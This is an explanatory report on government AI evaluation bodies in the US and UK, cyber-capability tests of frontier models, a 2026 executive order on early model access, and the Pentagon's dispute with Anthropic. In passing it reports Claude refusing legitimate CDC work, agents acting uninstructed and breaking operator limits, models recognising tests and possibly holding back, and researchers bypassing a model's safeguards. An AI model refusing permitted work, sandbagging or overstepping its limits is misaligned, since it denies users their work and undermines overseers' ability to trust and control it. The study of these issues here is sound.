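The American institute started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under Biden's order on AI. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes its main role as largely unchanged.

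The centre's duties changed somewhat. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists them as making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assessing foreign models. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That duty is awkward for a testing body, since a foreign regulator might well want to rely on its findings. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, objected that the original institute was supposed to work with academics and civil society as well as industry, while the new one is primarily a contact point for industry.

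In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated the older ones to fit the administration's priorities. NIST said it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes.

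White House officials told the centre to take down the announcement of these agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. In April, within days of the centre's new director starting, the White House had asked him to resign. He was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials linked the request to the administration's feud with the company. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in.

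The present name, which includes "Super Intelligence", came in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned that this could cause confusion, because researchers use the term for AI that outperforms people at every conceivable task.

Britain's institute also began in November 2023 and also dropped "Safety" from its name, replacing it with "Security" in February 2025. It has been more stable since.

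| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | £66 million |
| Staff | "Tiny", according to AP, with recent departures | More than 100 technical staff |
| Leadership | Acting director, who also runs NIST | Permanent chair, chief scientist and chief technology officer |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
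| Publication | Stopped in June 2026 | Published its Mythos Preview results in April and May 2026 |

AP put the budget of CAISI, the American institute, at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, although most frontier AI companies are American. The Pentagon's $200 million contract with Anthropic was equal to 20 years of CAISI's budget.

Both institutes hire from the companies they test. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister on AI, according to the institute. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. People with this background know where to look for flaws, but they may also have friends or future employers at the companies they test.

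### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Britain's AI Security Institute ran the best-documented government test of 2026. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the model that Bessent and Powell warned American banks about on 7 April.

UK AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

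Each of these exercises tests a single skill, but a real attack involves many stages in a row. UK AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each got ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, while several older models got fewer attempts with that limit or none. (A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) UK AISI counted how many of the 32 steps each model completed.

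Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computer part, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

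In May the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence that the model had improved. The two versions together succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts, and if they were equally capable, a gap of three or more would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence, because the April version never finished it. UK AISI concluded that later versions of one model can change its estimates noticeably. This matters for any test before release, since the company may keep training the model after testing ends.

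The simulations were also easier than real targets. Nobody was defending the networks, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system. But the model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further than the testers did.

The May results include a measure of how fast the models are improving. UK AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then works out the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the figure was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than both trends, but it is hard to say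 by how much because the test had become too easy. Only six tasks were longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on tokens.

Anyone could read these results, including the Federal Reserve officials who went at least three months without access to the model. Bank supervisors could not learn from them which banks were exposed, but they could compare Anthropic's claims with the findings of an evaluator that had no commercial interest in the model.

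### Whether a finding has changed a release

GPT-5 is probably the clearest case of a government finding that changed what customers got. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025 in response to UK AISI's attacks. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this delayed the release.

The government intervened far more forcefully with Fable 5 in June 2026, when Lutnick's export directive led Anthropic to switch the model off. But according to Anthropic, the finding behind that directive came from researchers at Amazon. Their prompts got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

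Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. It says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

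Anthropic says that CAISSI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as a reason for export controls. This fits Transformer's conclusion that CAISSI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. But CAISSI had stopped publishing by then, so Anthropic's statement is the only public account of what its testers thought.

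The testers did gain from the episode, because Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, its technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for government tests. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

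OpenAI's decision in June to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners doesn't seem to have been based on a government finding either. Ghaffary and Eastland attribute the decision to pressure from the administration and mention no test result.

### The dispute over CAISSI's independence

Hindustan Times reported that in June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the June order. The centre continued testing. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. That month's national security memorandum also left the centre out of its section on AI threats. In August members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

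Around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, to manage the centre jointly with him, according to CNA. Under the October plan to move three senior officials to the White House, the officials would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. On 8 November AP reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

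Critics worry that the White House could politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that someone could soften or bury a finding to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks the administration is turning model safety into a national security matter, which brings secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. AP reported no case of an altered finding.

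The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI, pointing instead to the Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump has commissioned from his science advisers. The administration's argument for the move came from a White House official in October, who said poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Some outsiders also think being near the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

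The people who decided on the June directive apparently made little use of CAISI's results, and even an independent tester isn't much use if nobody consults it. CAISI was never very independent. It belongs to a department whose duties include promoting American business and whose secretary the president can dismiss. UK AISI is also close to the head of government, since Leung advises the prime minister.

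The more worrying changes are the informal reporting and the lack of published results. Congress can ask who saw a finding and who changed it when the reporting line is written down, but an informal one may leave no record. Publication would provide another check, because outsiders could compare a finding with what the model later did. Officials have a reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed report might help an attacker choose a model or a method. But UK AISI published its success rates for Mythos Preview without revealing how the attacks worked, and the American centre could presumably do the same.

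### Goodwill, time and models that recognise tests

A tester that depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism. UK AISI could test GPT-5 as it did only because OpenAI granted access to its systems, and OpenAI could grant less next time. But companies also have reasons to continue the arrangement. People with national security expertise attack their products for free, and companies can quote the results, as Anthropic did in June. OpenAI has asked the US government to give CAISI more money and responsibility. Companies may also prefer a tester with an excellent reputation and mild findings.

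A law could force companies to hand over their models, but it would be harder to force their engineers to meet the testers every week and build special configurations for them, which seems to have provided much of the value in 2025. Private evaluators don't solve this problem, because companies can limit their access or stop using them, as AP notes. CAISI at least doesn't depend on the companies for its budget. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing has left if the largest companies are also hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that only the government can test a model against classified knowledge of weapons.

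Testers also have little time, whereas criminals can keep trying for months. If a model can carry out a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, a test with ten attempts would miss the ability about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Thirty attempts would reduce this to about 4% but take three times as much computing, which matters for a centre with $10 million a year. The computing power that Anthropic has promised would help, but it would also make the testers depend on the company for one more thing.

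OpenAI says that continuing work goes deeper than a single test before release. Its work with UK AISI on GPT-5 lasted about three months, while the June 2026 order sets a maximum of 30 days' early access. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent by attacking the released product, and its agreements allow for tests after release. Testing after release can't undo harm that has already happened, but it covers the version people are using.

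Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it suspected it was being tested. How much this matters depends on what the test measures. UK AISI told Mythos Preview to attack the network, so a model that recognised the simulation could distort the result only by failing on purpose. Its three successes are therefore solid evidence of ability, but a failure is weaker evidence because the model might have held back.

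Tests of how a model behaves when left alone are less reliable. If an agent can tell that testers are watching, its good behaviour is weak evidence that it will stay within its instructions at other times. Testers can make the setting more realistic, or read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. They can also look at records of what models did in ordinary work. Anthropic found the visa applications by searching its own records, but CAISSI and UK AISI can see such records only if a company chooses to share them.

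## The American framework for early access to new models

In June 2026 the US government gave companies a second way to show it unreleased models, alongside their agreements with CAISSI. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, puts the security agencies in the lead and covers only cyber capabilities, meaning a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The order is public, but the government has kept secret most of what it has set up under the order.

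### One model's path through the order

The order doesn't require a company to tell anyone about a model it is training. A company that wants to take part can ask the government during development whether the model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that the model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

A company will find it hard to guess whether the scheme covers its model. The EU publishes its criteria for sorting AI into risk tiers, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out, so a developer there can work out roughly where it stands. American agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore told developers of models with strong cyber skills that they should expect to have to ask whether they are covered. In practice, a company has to take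 the first step into the scheme to find out.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are responsible for the benchmark tests that Heron has to take. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's technology adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Pentagon. The wording is slightly ambiguous: strictly, it gives the NSA director the decision on where the threshold lies, but Cooley and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both read it as covering decisions about individual models too.

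If Heron falls below the threshold, the company has nothing more to do. If Heron passes it, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, and even three days would be within the terms. An earlier draft had 90 days, and industry leaders pushed for 14, according to The Record. The agencies must protect the model against leaks, theft and misuse by their own staff, since a stolen copy could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The order doesn't specify what they should do with the model while they have it.

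In the Federal Register text, this 30-day period comes before the company releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. These partners are organizations that get Heron early so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar tool. The order does not limit how long the partner stage lasts. If it lasted six weeks, ordinary customers would get Heron about ten weeks after the government did.

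The company and the government choose the partners together. The order mentions secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure as aims, but it contains no criteria for choosing them and no way to settle a disagreement. The company then decides when to release Heron to everyone. The order gives no official the power to stop the release, even if the tests went badly.

Under the order, a company faces no penalty if it refuses to submit Heron, withdraws halfway through or rejects the government's suggestions for partners.

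### The clause against licensing

Section 3(c) prevents officials from using the order's frontier-model section as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Trump could have told the Commerce Department not to use its other powers to impose such requirements, but the order does not do so.

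Lutnick's licence requirement for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was based on export law instead. He withdrew it on 30 June, writing that "a license is no longer required" to export or transfer the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. For 18 days, the government had required a licence for two frontier models while an order against creating such a requirement was in force.

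Companies can't enforce the clause in court either. Like most executive orders, this one ends with a paragraph that denies anyone a right to enforce the order against the government. A company that thought officials were treating the scheme as mandatory would have to sue under another law.

### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker into a system. The administration announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

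The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the search for software flaws, confirm that each flaw is real, decide which repairs are most urgent and distribute the patches. Without it, a bank and a power company that use the same free program might each pay to have an AI model search it, and both find the same flaw. The volunteers who maintain the program would have two reports to read, and a rural hospital that also uses it would not be told about the flaw. Coordination matters more as models improve, because they can find flaws faster than people can repair them.

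The Treasury runs the Gold Eagle clearinghouse with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, and open-source software providers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) said in its announcement that the clearinghouse had already begun to collect and rank vulnerabilities, using existing powers and resources, but gave no figures. Two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had promised to participate.

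The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still saw important open questions at the end of July. One gap particularly affects small organizations. The order directs CISA to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities use covered frontier models where appropriate, but American Banker noted that the government had not named any covered models.

A software maker might also wonder who else sees its flaws. The NSA, which helped set up the clearinghouse, breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. The US government has long had a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for use in spying. The order doesn't address whether an agency may keep secret a flaw that a company reports to Gold Eagle.

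### GPT-5.6 as a trial run

The government tried a version of the scheme on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before it had finished writing the rules. On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quoted a source who said the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

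Two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the president's technology adviser, asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI started with 20 partners. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. It added that it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

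CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The government then cleared the model for wide release, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July. OpenAI released it the next day, 13 days after the limited preview began.

GPT-5.6 therefore moved faster than the order's 30 days would have allowed, but with more government control than the order provides. Under the order, the company and the government choose partners jointly, and nobody has to approve the final release. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although it requires the security agencies to consult the head of CAISI's parent institute, NIST.

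### What is known about the August framework

The order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework with the companies. A White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The finished document should explain how a company gets a decision on its model, how the agencies will protect the model, and which trusted partners get early access.

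On 4 August, officials went over the framework with staff from the companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those attending. Forlini described the document as a draft and wasn't sure it was final, despite the official's statement. The AI Now Institute lists the same five large companies and Google as taking part in the process. Neither list includes xAI, but neither is presented as complete.

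The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and the White House doesn't seem to have released it since. A month after the CBS report, the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for public criteria for trusted partners.

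It is also unclear which models have gone through the finished process. GPT-5.6 came too early for it, as did Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said on 21 July it had given to the government before release.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which skills most worry the NSA. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process, and the White House official defended withholding the framework on different grounds, saying the administration didn't have to "broadcast" everything unclassified. An attacker would learn very little from rules on nondisclosure or on how a hospital applies for early access.

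Chris McGuire, who studies technology and China at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Because the terms are secret, a developer that wasn't invited in August can't plan for them, and American allies don't know whether they could become trusted partners.

### Whether companies can refuse

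Companies that want federal contracts have a reason to cooperate. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which buys AI models, and a company hoping to sell to the Pentagon might not want to refuse one of its agencies. The Pentagon has also used its purchasing power in a dispute, when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider building the 30 days into their release plans, and warned that the voluntary framework could become the basis for heavier federal oversight.

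On the other hand, the order attaches no contract to participation, and there is no public case of a company losing one because it withheld a model. The contracts so far are also small next to the companies' other business. Suppose Heron would bring in an extra $10 million a day. A 30-day wait would cost $300 million, so even the certain loss of a $200 million contract, the size of Anthropic's with the Pentagon, wouldn't make the wait worthwhile. (The wait costs less if the company needs part of that time for its own tests anyway, and a first contract can lead to bigger ones.)

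The threat of losing the whole market is much more persuasive. If officials could force Heron offline, at a cost of $1 billion in lost sales and customers, the company should accept the wait whenever it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a forced shutdown by more than 30 percentage points. The Fable 5 case suggests that this fear is reasonable. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. If those requests came before the export directive, the government asked for a withdrawal before compelling one.

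The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the directive. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. By that account, the government was responding to a dangerous flaw and would have acted no matter how cooperative the company had been. Anthropic denies that the workaround exposed any such abilities, and the government has not published test results that would settle the matter.

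OpenAI accepted a limited release of GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after the directive. According to The Information, which called such arrangements a "new normal", Altman told staff that this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. He may have been right, since GPT-5.6 was on general sale two weeks later. But if OpenAI agreed because that was the quickest way to market, its choice wasn't completely free.

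The claim that the scheme is compulsory in practice therefore seems mostly right for the leading American companies, though government contracts are probably a minor reason for this. Export law gives the government more leverage, even over companies that sell nothing to it.

The framework works less well on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once thousands of people have copies, the government can't take the model offline by sending the developer a letter, so the weeks before release are the only time a government test could prevent misuse. Officials and companies discussed open models at the August meetings, according to Axios, but what they decided isn't public. Chinese developers of such models have little reason to show them to the NSA.

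### Choosing trusted partners

The selection of partners could harm a developer in conflict with the administration, even if no official accused it of anything. Officials could take longer to approve its customers, or approve fewer of them, while a rival's customers were already using a comparable model. They could also exclude a bank or security company they disliked, leaving it to defend itself with weaker tools than its competitors had.

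Anthropic's experience gives some grounds for this worry. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organizations, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. After the export controls on Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for many of its partners in the United States and abroad.

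OpenAI's experience weakens the suspicion of political motives. The company wasn't in a public fight with the administration, yet officials also restricted its customers, and the source who spoke to Axios said this was simply what happened with models "of that caliber". Both companies got their models back on general sale within three weeks. The government also had a plausible security reason each time, and there is no public evidence that it rejected a partner for political reasons.

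Such evidence would be hard to find because, without public criteria, a rejected company can't show that it qualified and honest officials can't show that they treated it fairly. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organization does. A regional grid operator, for example, could then point to the criterion it met. Officials would still need to give reasons for a refusal, since many organizations would meet any sensible criteria and only a few can get access first.

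The federation also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models first, with the agencies keeping the final decision. These centres depend on the Pentagon for money rather than on AI companies, so they would do more to reassure a company that fears a rival's influence than one that has quarrelled with the Pentagon. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days.

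### Dangers that a cyber threshold misses

The order focuses on hacking, a danger that the government knows how to measure. The NSA has decades of experience in breaking into computers, and a narrow scheme was easier to build in 60 days than one that covered every risk. But a model can be dangerous without being especially good at hacking. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

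Biology is the clearest example. If Heron could guide someone through making a virus but was mediocre at breaking into networks, it would fall below the threshold, and the 30 days of access would never begin. Large general-purpose models tend to improve at many subjects together, so the cyber threshold may well cover most models with worrying biological skills. It would miss a specialized model trained on DNA sequences, a type that Biden's order treated separately. CAISI's agreements cover biological testing, which partly fills the gap for companies that have signed one.

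Loss of control is harder to fit into the scheme. A benchmark of ability might show that Heron can break into a company when a tester tells it to, but not whether Heron would do so uninstructed in the middle of another task, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The government has dealt with that danger separately. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. The practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits, and they also cover near misses. They advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, to give agents as little access as possible and to be able to shut them down quickly. This is sensible advice after the accidents of 2026, but it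 doesn't enable officials to examine a particular model.

Models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal, may fall entirely outside the order. A company can ask for a decision on any model "under development", so the NSA could in principle learn about one. But the 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, and a model kept for the company's own research has no such date.

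The government could close this gap by starting the 30-day period when a company first makes substantial internal use of a model. Agencies would then have to test more models, many of them unfinished, and companies would have to reveal research they now keep even from their trusted partners. A company might accept this in return for something it wanted, but under a voluntary scheme it could also refuse.

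## How governments buy frontier models, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Governments also get frontier models by paying for them, as a bank does. A paying agency can use a model on its own data, including secret data, and its staff learn what the model is good at. The agency can also pressure the supplier by threatening to buy from someone else.

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred contractors from using its products in Pentagon work, because the company had refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon issued two designations, each under a different law. A court in California has struck down one, and a court in Washington has upheld the other.

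### From the contract to the classified network

Federal agencies normally buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets rules on competition, pricing and disputes. For frontier models, the Pentagon instead used "other transaction" agreements, which Congress allows for prototypes and which are exempt from most of those rules. In the summer of 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each allowing it to spend up to $200 million. Actual spending may be much lower. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing.

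Much of what is public about the next steps comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic needed a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Some defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. The Pentagon could therefore end its own agreement with Anthropic and still have Claude in software it bought from other companies.

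Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model on a national security system, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The model stays the same until Anthropic trains a replacement and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test and approve it. An ordinary customer has less control, because the developer usually runs the model on servers it controls and can replace it overnight.

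An agency that buys commercial software usually accepts the seller's standard licence where federal law allows. An AI company's licence includes a usage policy, which lists things customers may not do with the model. For ordinary customers, Anthropic backs this policy with filters that can intervene while Claude is in use. The filter on Claude Gov can only record risk scores, and Anthropic can't see them. Anthropic's limits on military use therefore relied on a contractual promise by the Pentagon, and Anthropic had no direct way to detect a breach.

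Training works differently, because a model trained to refuse a request will refuse it on a classified network too. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem. The Pentagon later used the episode as evidence against the company.

Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for their models. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, announced deals for ChatGPT and Claude at $1, Google's Gemini at 47 cents an agency and xAI's Grok at 42 cents. Anthropic's offer covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. These prices can't have covered the cost of running the models. The companies presumably hoped agencies would get used to their products and pay full price later.

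### Whether officials need to use the models they oversee

Officials who use a model every day learn things they wouldn't learn from a briefing, such as how often it makes mistakes and how confident it sounds when it does. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues more broadly that governments should adopt frontier AI, because regulators without it won't be able to keep up with companies that use AI heavily. Agencies without experienced staff also can't compare products or oversee their suppliers, so the suppliers gain influence over them. The gap tends to widen, since an organization that uses AI well gains the money and expertise to use it better.

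Vaintrob also warns that a government that adopts AI slowly may have to do it in a hurry after a crisis, when agencies cut corners on testing and the companies have more bargaining power. She reported in April 2025 that the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left the civilian agencies, including most of those that would regulate AI, far behind. The cheap deals came a few months later. The military has since moved even faster. Nextgov/FCW reported almost 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, in July 2026.

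Vaintrob herself raises several objections. An agency that relies on a company's model for its daily work may be reluctant to act against that company. Whoever controls a government AI system could influence what it does, perhaps without its users noticing. Regular use might also make officials complacent about the risks.

Ordinary use also teaches officials little about the dangers that matter most. An official who drafts memos with a model for a year won't find out whether it could help someone make a virus. Government testers can test for that only because developers often give them versions with fewer safeguards.

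The Pentagon's conduct is further evidence that agencies can use a model without understanding it. It had used Claude since 2024, but in its March 2026 memo justifying the designation, it warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models. Either a senior official at one of the government's heaviest users of AI misunderstood a basic fact about the product, or he understood it and the memo was still wrong.

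The argument is more convincing when agencies acquire expertise along with the model. Vaintrob also wants them to hire technical staff who can build and test AI systems. Those staff could use their experience with a model to judge it, but a $1 subscription doesn't pay for hiring them.

### The Pentagon's demand

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

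Anthropic limited Claude's use in autonomous warfare because it thought the model wasn't yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law wasn't written to address what AI makes possible. For example, US agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. Officials could never read all those records by hand, but a model could combine them into profiles of almost everyone.

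On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Relations with Anthropic got worse that month after one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. The executive had made the comment to a software vendor, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop anything. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

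Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

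The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth said that no company that did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if that activity had nothing to do with defence.

The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, signed a four-page memo setting out the risk on 2 March. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Days later, the Pentagon's chief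 information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the law behind one of the designations sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the other designation on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's bans. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing on 8 April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

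### The Pentagon's case

In a democracy, voters can remove the people who decide what the military does, and Congress and the courts can restrain them, but Anthropic's management is unelected. If a supplier can forbid an operation that Congress has allowed and the president has ordered, it takes over part of their decision. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this argument in April after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. He said military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

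Limits on use also cause practical problems in combat. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander whose base is under attack from a swarm of drones may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time to call the company. Suing it afterwards for breach of contract wouldn't help him. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, blames "operational uncertainty" on suppliers who reserve control over lawful military uses.

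Even a supplier that never interferes can train refusals into its model, and the Pentagon can't find them all in advance because it can't test every possible request. The Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that people might die if a model refused mid-operation. At the CDC, Claude did sometimes refuse work the government considered legitimate.

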